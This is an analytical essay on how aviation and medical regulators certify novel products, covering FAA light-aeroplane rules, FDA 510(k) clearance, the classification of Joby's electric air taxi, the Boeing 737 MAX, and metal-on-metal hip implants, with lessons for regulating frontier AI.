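# Certifying a new kind of technology before standards exist: aviation, medicine and frontier AI

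## What certification does, and what is missing when a product is new

To certify a product, a public authority examines it, usually before anyone may sell or use it, and finds that it meets a list of safety requirements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does similar work for drugs and medical devices, though it calls this "approval" or "clearance". In both fields the manufacturer designs and tests the product, and the agency decides whether the evidence is good enough.

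Most applications are for products much like earlier ones, and the agency works from rules it wrote for those earlier products. Occasionally a firm applies to certify a product that no existing rule fits.

### A light aeroplane

A four-seat, single-engine aeroplane of the sort flying schools use belongs to the normal category, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) define as aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of no more than 19,000 pounds. The rules for this category are called part 23.

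A requirement states what the product must do or be. For example, aeroplanes must meet a requirement on stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the aeroplane then drops and may roll. Under section 23.2150, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Stall characteristics, stall warning, and spins*, the aeroplane must remain controllable in a stall, in both straight and turning flight, and the pilot must get a clear warning early enough to avoid stalling by accident. The requirement deliberately contains no numbers. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced detailed design rules with broader statements of performance and left the detail to other documents.

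Many of those documents are standards. A standard, in this sense, is a published technical text with detailed specifications for a design or a test, often the joint work of many engineers under a body such as ASTM International. (Confusingly, the FAA also calls its own requirements "airworthiness standards".)

A manufacturer can rely on a standard only once the FAA has accepted it as a means of compliance, meaning a test, analysis or inspection that counts as proof that the product meets a requirement. For stalls, the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) includes an ASTM text on low-speed flight, with changes. A test pilot stalls the aeroplane below 25,000 feet and, using the controls normally, must be able to keep it from rolling or swinging off its heading by more than 20 degrees while entering the stall and recovering from it. The FAA replaced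 ASTM's wording of this limit with its own. It also refused to count descent arrest systems, such as a parachute for the whole aeroplane, towards the stall requirement. A manufacturer may propose a different means of compliance, but that also needs the FAA's acceptance.

Stalls are one of dozens of subjects that the requirements cover. The full list of requirements that a particular product must meet is its certification basis. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules, it normally consists of the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applied, plus any special conditions, which are extra requirements that the FAA writes for a novel feature. For the Cessna 172R, a light aeroplane, EASA, the European aviation regulator, gives the reference date as 25 September 1995, the day of the application to the FAA. Fixing the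 date lets engineers design to a stable set of requirements. However, an application for a light aeroplane lapses after three years unless the FAA agreed to a longer period at the start, and a manufacturer that overruns must apply again or accept a later date.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the route from application to approval into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the agency and applies, with a three-view drawing and some basic data. The FAA convenes a board and settles the certification basis. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA checks that the proposed methods are sound. While the manufacturer prepares for production, the FAA audits the factory. Testing, the most rigorous phase, comes next. The manufacturer must complete structural and ground tests before the certification flights,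 and FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings. Once the manufacturer has shown that it matches, nobody may alter the aircraft before the FAA tests it.

The FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that the design meets the safety requirements set for it. It issues a production certificate after the manufacturer has shown that its factory can build aircraft that conform to the design.

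A manufacturer that has shown that its product complies with the rules has a legal right to a type certificate, but the FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This clause matters more for a new kind of product than for a familiar one, because it covers dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

### A blood pressure monitor

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need (FDA, *The 510(k) Program*, 2014). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements specific to the type of device. Class III is for devices where general controls are not enough and the FDA lacks the information to write special ones. These typically need premarket approval, in which the manufacturer has to demonstrate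 safety and effectiveness independently of any other device.

Most manufacturers take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put its share of devices needing premarket review at about 98%. The manufacturer picks a device already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that its technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

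The FDA (2026) cleared an upper-arm blood pressure monitor from Shenzhen Ziqing Medical Equipment in this way on 3 June. The predicate was another firm's monitor, which works on the same principle. The applicant listed each difference, including a top cuff pressure of 290 mmHg instead of 299 and a built-in lithium battery instead of four AAA cells. It relied on three published standards for electrical medical equipment to address the battery change. To test accuracy, the applicant followed an international standard for clinical validation and tried the monitor on 87 people, comparing its readings with those taken using a stethoscope and a calibrated mercury gauge. It reported accuracy within 3 mmHg and no adverse effects.

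The amount of evidence required depends on how much the new device differs from the old one. The FDA (2025) cleared a Microlife monitor based on a comparison with the firm's earlier model. Microlife ran a clinical validation of the changed cuff, which could affect the readings, but not of the smaller casing or the missing computer link. The route is still more than a formality, as the average submission now exceeds 1,000 pages, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

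The FAA checks an aeroplane against a list of requirements, and the FDA compares this kind of device with a similar existing one. In both cases, much of the safety argument already exists because people know how such products go wrong.

### Approval regulation

Both systems fit the definition of approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Under this kind of regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

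Certification needs both the testing and the veto. A firm that only has a duty to test can go ahead whatever the results. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 American order on AI (since revoked), required developers to report certain test results but did not require a regulator's approval before release. Without tests, a regulator with a veto has little to judge by. Together, the two change how firms behave. The regulator probably sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and a firm with other products in development has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost to these tests rather than to the agency's decision. They also stress that the arrangement depends on conditions outside the regulator's rules, such as being able to tell who is developing what.

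Checks after release catch problems missed by checks before release, such as the stall test and the 87-person trial. The holder of a type certificate must report thirteen kinds of failure, including engine and brake failures, to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. The FDA can require more trials of a drug it has approved, seek changes to the label, or take the drug off the market. The better a regulator is at noticing trouble after release and reversing its decision, the less it has to know beforehand, provided the first failures are small enough to learn from.

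### What a new technology lacks

The Cessna and the blood pressure monitor both had four things that a new technology may lack: a category, agreed requirements, accepted tests and a record of failures.

A product's category determines which rules apply. At the FDA, a new type of device with no predicate automatically falls into class III, even if it is fairly harmless, and stays there unless the agency reclassifies it. In aviation, when the maker of an electric air taxi applied for certification, the FAA had neither airworthiness standards for such aircraft nor any accepted consensus standards for proving compliance (FAA, 2022).

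Without a category, the regulator has no agreed list of requirements. It can borrow rules from neighbouring categories, but must then work out which ones still make sense. For example, a stall rule written for aeroplanes does not specify what should happen when a hovering machine loses power.

Agreeing on tests is a separate problem, since people can agree on what they want from a product long before they agree on how to measure it. The FAA states in a footnote to its 2026 list of means of compliance that the methods are for traditional light aeroplanes, and that it must evaluate and perhaps modify them for novel designs. A new machine might easily pass the 20-degree stall test and still be dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure.

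Drug reviewers also have a record of past failures. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. Reviewers know that many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, and they have measurements and statistics for the harm. Although a drug could in theory go wrong in endless ways, reviewers know where to look for most of the risk.

I would be a mistake to treat these as four separate gaps, because the record of failures feeds the rest.

 

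The FAA tailored its accepted stall standards to loss of control at low altitude, because that scenario accounts for most loss-of-control accidents among light aeroplanes. It could know this only from decades of light aeroplane flights and crashes. Standards are based on experience of a product in use, but a regulator ordinarily checks a product against standards before permitting its use.

Testing before release only partly solves this circular problem. Prototypes fly before certification and drugs go through trials, but these provide a limited amount of experience. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident on each flight, independently of other flights, the chance that 1,000 test flights pass without one is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. Tests are also better at finding failures that somebody thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests of financial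 institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator in this position can approve a dangerous product or block a good one. The FDA described both dangers in *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 memorandum that it replaced in 2014. If reviewers judged equivalence too broadly, devices with new risks would reach the market without adequate control. If they judged it too narrowly, manufacturers would face the burdens of premarket approval unnecessarily.

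Blocking good products can lead to deaths. Before the FAA rewrote its light-aeroplane rules in 2016, an advisory committee told it that the industry generally saw avoiding novel approaches as the only way to reduce the business risk of certifying a new design. The committee also considered the detailed rules of the time a major barrier to fitting safety-enhancing equipment to existing aeroplanes. A cautious rule can therefore harm passengers as well as shareholders.

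The harms caused by too much caution are much harder to find than those caused by unsafe products. A crash involving a certified aeroplane leaves wreckage and a list of the dead, and the certificate shows which agency approved the design, but nobody can name the pilot who would have been saved by a safer design that a manufacturer dropped because certification looked too expensive. Official figures have the same bias. The FDA can report that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a class I or class II recall (the share over a device's whole life is presumably higher), but it has no matching count of useful devices that never reached a patient. In 2016 the FAA did put a value on part of the cost of caution, estimating that its new rules would bring $17.9 million in safety benefits and $9.9 million in cost savings, against costs of $3.9 million. Those totals don't include a figure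 for aeroplanes that nobody tried to build.

Officials who are held accountable mainly for visible harm will probably lean towards refusing approval. How strongly is less clear, because a firm with money at stake can complain loudly about delay, and the harm delay does to patients with no other treatment is also visible.

### Frontier AI and the order of the steps

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the software through which it acts. Carpenter and Ezell add that such systems are usually expensive to develop, open to misuse, and a risk to society as a whole. Frontier AI lacks the same four things. A system that does many jobs has no single intended use to classify it by. There is no settled list of requirements, or of tests to show that a system meets them. The record of failures is short and comes largely from models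 that newer ones have replaced.

Aviation and medical regulators have had to decide about new products anyway. Put in order, the steps they take are these:

1. Decide whether the product is new, and which legal route it should take.
2. Write safety criteria for that one product.
3. Agree with the manufacturer on what will count as proof.
4. Approve in stages, so that permission widens as evidence from the previous stage comes in.
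5. Set operating limits on where, how, by whom and for whom people may use the product.
6. Watch the product in service, and withdraw approval if necessary.
7. Turn the single decisions into general rules for the applicants who come later.

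## Deciding whether a product is new and which route it takes

A regulator that treats a product as familiar uses an existing list of requirements and accepts the assumptions behind them, but if it treats the product as new, it has to write at least part of the list itself. It makes this choice near the start of an application, when it knows least about the product. The applicant knows far more and usually wants the product treated as familiar, because that route is faster and cheaper.

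### The FAA's options

On the ordinary route, under section 21.17(a) of the eCFR, an aircraft has to meet only the existing standards for its category. The manufacturer knows from the start what it must prove, but the standards protect passengers only if the new aircraft fails in roughly the same ways as earlier ones.

Some aircraft fit an existing category except for one novel feature. For these, the FAA keeps the existing standards and adds special conditions under section 21.16. It must first find that the regulations lack "adequate or appropriate safety standards" because of the feature. The special conditions must hold the product to the same level of safety as the regulations. The main advantage of this route is that the FAA writes only the missing standards. However, special conditions address particular features, so they can miss dangers that come from the way several features work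 together.

The FAA can use the special class route in section 21.17(b) for a whole aircraft of a kind that has no standards, such as an airship or a glider. It picks suitable portions from seven existing sets of rules, which cover aeroplanes, rotorcraft, balloons, engines and propellers, or adopts other criteria that it finds equally safe. The FAA can then consider the aircraft as a whole and does not have to treat it as an aeroplane. However, the criteria take a lot of writing, and until they are finished the applicant does not know exactly what it will have to prove.

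That can take a long time. The AW609 is a civil tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swing forward once it is airborne. Its makers announced it in 1996 and expected to use the special class route. Hirschberg (2022) reported in *The FAA makes a U-turn on its approach to powered-lift* that more than 25 years later the manufacturer still lacked the FAA's acceptance on several basic issues. He attributed up to half of the delay to the FAA and much of the rest to changes in the business and the technology.

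The FAA can also make a finding of equivalent safety, which has a narrower use. Under section 21.21(b)(1), it can still certify an aircraft that does not comply with a provision if other factors compensate. For instance, a manufacturer might replace a required warning light with a spoken warning. This suits cases where everyone agrees on the danger and only the remedy is new. If the danger itself is new, no existing provision covers it, and the FAA needs special conditions or a special class.

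### The FDA's options

The FDA's choice depends on whether a device has a predicate and on how much harm it could do. The 510(k) route, which compares a device with its predicate, is the narrowest review and costs the least. By law its standard fee is 4.5% of the fee for premarket approval, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time. For premarket approval the target is 180 days, or 320 if an advisory panel meets. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court cited an average of 1,200 hours of agency work for a premarket approval and 20 for a 510(k) review. Those figures are old, and the gap has probably narrowed as submissions have grown, but the difference explains why manufacturers look hard for a predicate. The advantage of premarket approval is that the evidence for a new device does not depend on an earlier one, so an earlier device's faults do not carry over into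 the argument for the new one.

De Novo classification lies between the two. Congress created it in 1997 for devices that fell into class III, the strictest class, only because nothing like them was on the market. The applicant argues that its device poses a low or moderate risk and that general controls, with special controls if necessary, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. Since 2012 firms have been able to apply directly, whereas before they had to file a 510(k) and have the FDA reject it first.

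If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type of device and sets its special controls, as it did in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease. Later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate. This is good for patients and competitors, but the first applicant pays for evidence that makes it cheaper for rivals to enter the market. A premarket approval gives the first applicant more protection, because a rival normally has to produce its own evidence.

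The two agencies also differ in what happens when nobody has decided how to classify a product. The FDA puts it in class III by default, which may be much too strict, but the manufacturer knows the product's class and can argue for a less strict one. The FAA has no such default, so its officials' disagreement about electric air taxis could go on for years.

### Electric air taxis

The air taxis take off vertically, like helicopters, and then fly on wings. They fit well into a category the FAA defined in 1997, "powered-lift", which covers aircraft that rely mainly on their engines for vertical take-off, landing and slow flight, and on their wings for level flight. The FAA created a pilot qualification for the category to be ready for the civil tiltrotor, but it never wrote airworthiness standards or operating rules to go with it.

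When the FAA rewrote part 23, its rules for light aeroplanes, in 2016, it told one air taxi developer that it planned to move unusual aeroplanes out of the special class and into part 23. Joby Aviation, which applied in 2018 to certify a four-passenger air taxi, took that route. In May 2020 it became the first air taxi developer to agree a certification basis with the FAA, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases First eVTOL Certification Basis For Comment* (2022). The basis was part 23 plus special conditions.

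People inside the FAA had disagreed about which route to use. The Transportation Department's Inspector General later audited the dispute, and Revolution.Aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways* gives both sides' arguments. Supporters of the aeroplane route pointed out that the new part 23 was meant for innovative designs, that these aircraft fly like aeroplanes most of the time, and that special conditions could cover the rest. They also thought this route would be the quickest, because no powered-lift standards existed. Their opponents, who included managers and technical and legal staff, replied that the aircraft met the definition of powered-lift and therefore belonged in the special class.

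Both arguments were reasonable, and the FAA had no good way of deciding between them. Seven of the ten employees the auditors asked said they were frustrated by the leadership's insistence on aeroplanes. In a 2021 internal survey, some staff said they were afraid to raise problems because of intimidation or because they thought the decision had already been made (FLYING's *DOT*). That year the FAA dropped its work on rules for commercial powered-lift flights and tried to abolish the category altogether.

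The aeroplane route seems to have failed because of a problem with pilots. The FAA's flight standards office concluded in 2021 that, even if part 23 could cover the aircraft, it could not cover their pilots, because the 1997 qualification applied to anything that met the definition of powered-lift. AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria* relayed a Reuters report that instead linked the change of route to the audit. On 17 March 2022 Joby's chief executive was still telling Congress that "no significant new regulations are needed" (Bevirt, 2022, *Written Testimony of JoeBen Bevirt*). In late April the FAA switched to the special class. According to Hirschberg, it apparently told only three of its 16 applicants with electric aircraft, and it made a public statement on 9 May, after the trade press had reported the switch.

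In a June 2023 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that for over four years the FAA had made limited progress in deciding which route to use, mainly because it had defined a category without writing standards for it. The auditors also found that the change had surprised the industry, and that the FAA had not settled the role of its centre for emerging technologies. A council of executives set up to coordinate the work had met formally once. The FAA accepted all four recommendations, which included faster rulemaking and a process for handling internal disagreement, but denied that the debate had harmed applicants' programmes.

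The switch probably disrupted certification of the aircraft itself very little. Hirschberg wrote that the industry had spent tens of thousands of hours preparing for part 23. However, Joby Aviation's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2022* (2022) reported that the vast majority of the rules in its certification basis had stayed the same and that Joby had signed a revised version by July. The share of Joby's means of compliance that the FAA had accepted fell from close to 80% before the change to about 74% shortly after it, then rose to 84% by the next quarter. Joby had good reason to reassure its shareholders, but the FAA's proposed criteria, published that November, support its account because they drew largely on part 23.

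The larger setback came from the rules for operating the aircraft and qualifying its pilots. Joby's air taxi could have used existing operating rules as an aeroplane, but as powered-lift it could not carry paying passengers. Civilian pilots could not qualify without experience in civil powered-lift aircraft, and the FAA had certified none. The FAA had to write new rules and expected to finish in late 2024. In its *JOBY Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), Joby Aviation moved its first passenger service from 2024 to 2025. It gave the wait for these rules as the external reason, and also cited gaps in its own team and trouble turning prototypes into parts it could certify.

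The FAA finished the operating rules in November 2024. Yet Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that Joby and its rival Archer now expected their first American passengers in 2027, and that Joby had not given a date for its type certificate. Most of that later delay must have other causes, such as unfinished flight testing. A new type takes five to nine years to certify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026), so Joby would not be unusually late even without the dispute.

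The dispute over how to classify the aircraft therefore had only a modest effect on what its manufacturer had to prove, but a large effect on who could fly it and for what purpose. FAA technical staff told the auditors that the agency would have stayed on schedule if it had completed the commercial rules it began in 2017. Completing them would have been an easy precaution while the argument over whether the aircraft was an aeroplane continued.

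### The Boeing 737 MAX

The air taxi makers wanted their aircraft classified as aeroplanes, but the FAA eventually refused. It did let Boeing treat the 737 MAX as another version of an aeroplane first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A manufacturer that alters a certified aircraft rarely has to start again. It needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole design. Otherwise it amends the old one under section 21.101, known as the changed-product rule, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*. The change, and every area it affects, must meet current requirements. But the manufacturer may use older requirements if the FAA finds that:

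- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the area in question; or
- the newer requirement would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft's general configuration is different, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. This rule is sensible because without it, a manufacturer might leave out a useful improvement to avoid reopening the whole design. But someone has to know the original assumptions and notice when one no longer holds.

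The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aeroplane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail surface to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. MCAS helped the MAX handle like its predecessor, which mattered commercially because airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly it without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aeroplane if its pilots needed such training.

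In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. Earlier 737s had no system that could do this. The old assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a runaway tail surface now had to cover a new kind of failure.

Boeing did not tell the FAA's reviewers everything it knew about MCAS. It had designed the software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and raised the movement it could command at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension to low speeds. The group's report omitted MCAS, as did the manuals for pilots at US airlines. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS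 within four seconds. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Delegation is part of the explanation. The FAA has let manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf since the 1950s. It now authorises teams of a manufacturer's employees to manage a certification programme and approve engineering work, but not to issue an original type certificate. The FAA could hardly check every part of an airliner itself, and the engineers who designed a system often understand it best. But the arrangement leaves much of the judgement about what is new to people whose employer profits when less is judged to be new.

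An international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The panel thought the process worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects or for how pilots would react to them. Concealment was only part of the problem, because an honest applicant could have made the same mistake.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about large airliners, including details of systems that can act on the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. Congress also told the agency to work towards judging changes in the context of the whole aircraft. Progress on this looks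 slow. As of August 2026, the FAA has amended section 21.101 only once since the act, in 2024, to add fuel-efficiency standards. The FAA (2022) still listed certification and its oversight of delegation among its main management challenges.

### Chains of predicates

Medical devices can become very different from familiar ones through a series of small changes. The FDA may have cleared a device's predicate by comparing it with an earlier device, and so on back to devices sold before the 1976 law. Suppose that each device in a chain has a lifespan 2% shorter than its predicate's, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. After 30 steps, the newest device lasts only 0.98^30, or about 55%, as long as the original.

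*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The chain included 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using, partly because so many patients needed them replaced. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Data from England and Wales showed that around 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips.

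Because the hip was labelled as a familiar kind of product, the manufacturer did not have to run a trial. The label also hid the poor record of the early metal hips, which was the most useful fact about the hip's predecessors. A predicate has to have been legally on the market, but nobody has to show that it worked well.

The same weakness affected surgical mesh. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a mesh sling for incontinence, in 1999, but other slings that had used it as a predicate stayed on sale. A firm's own recall does not normally disqualify a predicate, let alone the devices cleared on the basis of it. The FDA moved transvaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh. It also began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements in 2016.

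Despite these cases, comparison suits some products, such as blood pressure monitors, because a short test can reveal whether the readings are still right. A hip implant, however, can take years to fail. Comparison on paper is weakest where harm appears slowly and nobody checks how the predicate performed.

### Questions for whoever classifies the product

Four questions would have exposed most of these mistakes.

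1. *In what ways can this product fail that the older one could not?* For the MAX, the answer was a software system that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one bad sensor. If a serious new failure exists, the regulator needs at least a new requirement for it, however familiar the rest of the product is.
2. *Which assumptions in the older product's safety argument still hold?* The applicant should list them and give evidence for each, including assumptions about what users will do.
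3. *How does the product compare with the original, and how did the original do?* A comparison with the latest version hides gradual drift, and a comparison without service records can hide a failure.
4. *What else depends on the label?* In the air taxi case, pilot qualifications and permission to carry passengers depended on it. The offices responsible for those rules need to take part in the decision before the regulator announces it.

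Signs of a wrong classification often appear before anyone gets hurt. A product that a regulator has called familiar may be new if the exceptions and special conditions keep growing, if the applicant needs several predicates to cover one device, or if a feature exists mainly to make the product resemble an older one. A request to leave such a feature out of the manual is a particularly bad sign. If a regulator has treated a familiar product as new, the criteria may mostly copy an existing rulebook, or applicants may repeat tests whose results everyone can predict.

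Failing to decide can also be a mistake. The regulator should set a date for the decision, name the official who will make it and record any dissenting view. If the evidence is still balanced on that date, the regulator can choose by comparing the harm each mistake would cause. Extra tests for a familiar product waste money and delay its benefits, but too few tests for a new one can kill people. The stricter route is therefore usually the better provisional choice where a failure could be fatal and hard to reverse. The applicant should then have a clear way to argue for a lighter route, as the maker of a low-risk new device can at the FDA.

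## Writing safety criteria for a single product

Once a regulator accepts that a product is new, it has to write down what would make that product safe enough. Old rules are hard to borrow because they depend on often unstated assumptions about how things fail.

To write safety criteria for an electric air taxi, the FAA reviewed existing rules to determine which still made sense. The FDA instead began with the ways a wrong result could harm a patient when it wrote criteria for software that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor.

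### The criteria for Joby's air taxi

Joby's air taxi, the JAS4-1, weighs up to 4,800 pounds at take-off and has six electric engines that tilt forwards for cruising. Once the FAA put the aircraft in the special class, it had to write the requirements itself. It published the *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* on 8 March 2024, 16 months after the draft. Joby's original November 2018 application had passed its three-year limit, so the existing rules that applied were those in force on 14 June 2022.

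The FAA adopted existing rules unchanged for much of the document. It took whole sections on materials, structural strength and emergency conditions from part 23. It took others from part 33, which covers engines, and part 35, which covers propellers. One of the part 35 sections requires a propeller to withstand hitting a four-pound bird. In a note, the FAA says to read "airplane" as "aircraft".

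Where the old rules did not fit, the FAA wrote new requirements with the prefix JS4. For example, JS4.2150 keeps the part 23 requirement for a controllable stall and a clear warning whenever the wing supplies part of the lift. When the propellers alone hold the aircraft up, the pilot must instead get a clear warning before the aircraft leaves controlled flight. Other JS4 requirements deal with dangers that barely arise with a petrol engine, such as arcing in high-voltage wiring, stress from electromagnetic forces and electrocution. The FAA also drew on its helicopter rules, requiring that the pilot be able to control the aircraft in a hover in a 17-knot wind from any direction.

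The duty to match the safety of existing standards gives the FAA a benchmark it can defend, but the benchmark also limits what the FAA requires. Several commenters wanted Joby to monitor the airframe in service to check the assumptions behind its structural design. The FAA declined because it does not require this of other aircraft. That seems a weak reason, since a new design rests on more untested assumptions than an old one and monitoring it would reveal more.

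The lack of a service record also caused trouble for the structural criteria. Under JS4.2200, the structure must withstand manoeuvres at least as severe as those that "service history shows" may occur. Commenters pointed out that the JAS4-1 has no service history. The FAA answered that Joby should use the history of helicopters and small aeroplanes. This is sensible for hovering and cruising, but neither kind of aircraft switches between rotor lift and wing lift in flight. After other comments, the FAA added a requirement to work out the loads for that transition too.

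### What the commenters changed

The FAA received responses from 46 commenters. They included the aviation authorities of Europe, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Japan and China, rival developers such as Archer and Lilium, established manufacturers such as Airbus, and an American pilots' union. Several of their comments exposed mistakes or gaps:

- The draft allowed for failures of the thrust controls on the assumption that the pilot could take over by hand. Commenters doubted that anyone could fly the aircraft by adjusting individual engines and propellers. The FAA agreed and deleted the provision, leaving the question to a safety analysis of the whole aircraft.
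- The draft required a safe landing in wind without giving a wind speed. The figure of 17 knots came from the comments.
- The FAA had proposed a compulsory device to scare birds away. It dropped the idea because there was too little evidence that such devices work.
- The battery must now be designed to limit the danger to rescuers after a crash, as well as to the people on board.
- The FAA removed requirements for things Joby had not asked to do, such as aerobatics, landing on water and deliberate flight into ice.

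The FAA rejected many other suggestions. Several commenters wanted specific requirements for batteries, covering the spread of fire, punctures and leaks of toxic gas. The FAA agreed that these were hazards, but thought that its general requirements covered them and that the details belonged in the means of compliance.

### From "loss of thrust" to "critical change of thrust"

The most instructive change concerned the draft's requirement that the aircraft cope with a "critical loss of thrust", a phrase the FAA had copied from its older rules. In those rules, the loss comes from an engine stopping. On a conventional aeroplane with two engines, the applicant works out which engine's failure does more harm and shows that the pilot can still fly the aircraft without it.

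The JAS4-1 uses its engines for both lift and steering, and a computer adjusts them continually. A fault could therefore leave an engine running but producing too much or too little thrust, or pointing the wrong way.

An engine that jams at an angle affects the aircraft differently from one that stops, so an analysis of stopped engines would miss this failure. As a rough example, suppose that the aircraft hovers at its full weight of 4,800 pounds and that its six engines share the load equally, at 800 pounds each. If one stops, the aircraft loses 800 pounds of lift on one side. If the engine instead keeps running but jams at 30 degrees from the vertical, its upward thrust falls only to 800 × cos 30°, or about 693 pounds, but it also pushes the aircraft sideways with a force of 800 × sin 30°, or 400 pounds.

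Commenters asked what "critical loss of thrust" meant for such an aircraft. The FAA conceded that the assumptions behind the phrase were no longer valid and replaced it with "critical change of thrust", which it defined as "the most adverse effect on performance or handling qualities" from failures of the flight controls or propulsion. The definition covers single failures and combinations of failures, except those the applicant shows to be extremely improbable.

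The new definition requires the applicant to find only the worst cases, which addresses one commenter's warning that it might be impractical to analyse every partial loss of power. There may be more than one worst case, because the failure that most reduces the rate of climb may not be the one that makes the aircraft hardest to control. The definition also covers combinations, which matters because a single software fault could affect several engines.

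To apply the definition, an applicant would probably list the ways the engines, tilting mechanisms and flight computers can fail, and set aside the extremely improbable ones. It would then work out the effect of the rest in each phase of flight. For the worst failures, it must show that the aircraft can continue to fly and land safely from any point in its approved range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres.

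The FAA used a different replacement phrase in the stall requirement, where the old phrase would have forced test pilots to create a dangerous failure during a stall test. The new phrase was "sudden change of thrust", meaning an ordinary change that the pilot or the computer has commanded.

The FAA wrote this draft for one aircraft, which it knew had six tilting engines, but still carried over an assumption that did not fit. The agency changed the wording only after outsiders asked what it meant.

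### How much must still work after a failure

"Continued safe flight and landing" is the FAA's general standard for what an aircraft must be able to do after a failure. The draft set one level of performance, and European, British and Canadian authorities, Airbus, the pilots' union and others asked for a higher one. The FAA kept that level, calling it "essential performance", and added an optional level called "increased performance".

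Essential and increased performance differ most near the ground. With essential performance, the pilot must be able to keep control and land without exceptional skill, strength or alertness, though not necessarily at the intended place. With increased performance, the aircraft must also be able to climb clear of obstacles and reach its destination or a planned alternative.

| After a critical change of thrust | Essential performance | Increased performance |
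|---|---|---|
| During take-off | The pilot can stop or land safely from any point up to 50 feet | The pilot can stop or land before a decision point, and can continue the take-off after it |
| While climbing on propeller lift | No minimum rate, but the applicant must work out how much height the aircraft loses where it cannot fly level | At least 100 feet per minute at 200 feet, and 150 at 1,000 feet |
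| During the approach | The pilot can land safely from any point | Before a decision point, the pilot can land and stop safely or abandon the landing and climb away |

Both levels also require a "controlled emergency landing" when the aircraft can no longer produce the thrust it needs, whatever the cause, including an empty battery or bad maintenance. The pilot must be able to choose the direction and place of touchdown, and the design must reasonably protect the occupants from serious injury, though the aircraft may be damaged. The FAA wanted a capability equivalent to that of an aeroplane, which can glide without power, or a helicopter, which can descend with the air turning its rotor. It rejected a commenter's request to require only a controlled descent, without a choice of landing place.

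Joby can seek approval at either level or both, with different operating limits for each.

### Europe's special condition

Europe had already written requirements for such aircraft. EASA reviewed more than 150 designs before it issued its special condition in July 2019. In Europe, a special condition can be a complete set of rules. EASA's *Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2021) explains that the agency developed a full set of specifications for small aircraft that take off vertically because no suitable ones existed. The first version covered aircraft with up to nine passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 3,175 kg, according to AIN's *EASA Issues Special Condition To Govern VTOL Aircraft* (2019). EASA later raised the weight limit to 5,700 kg.

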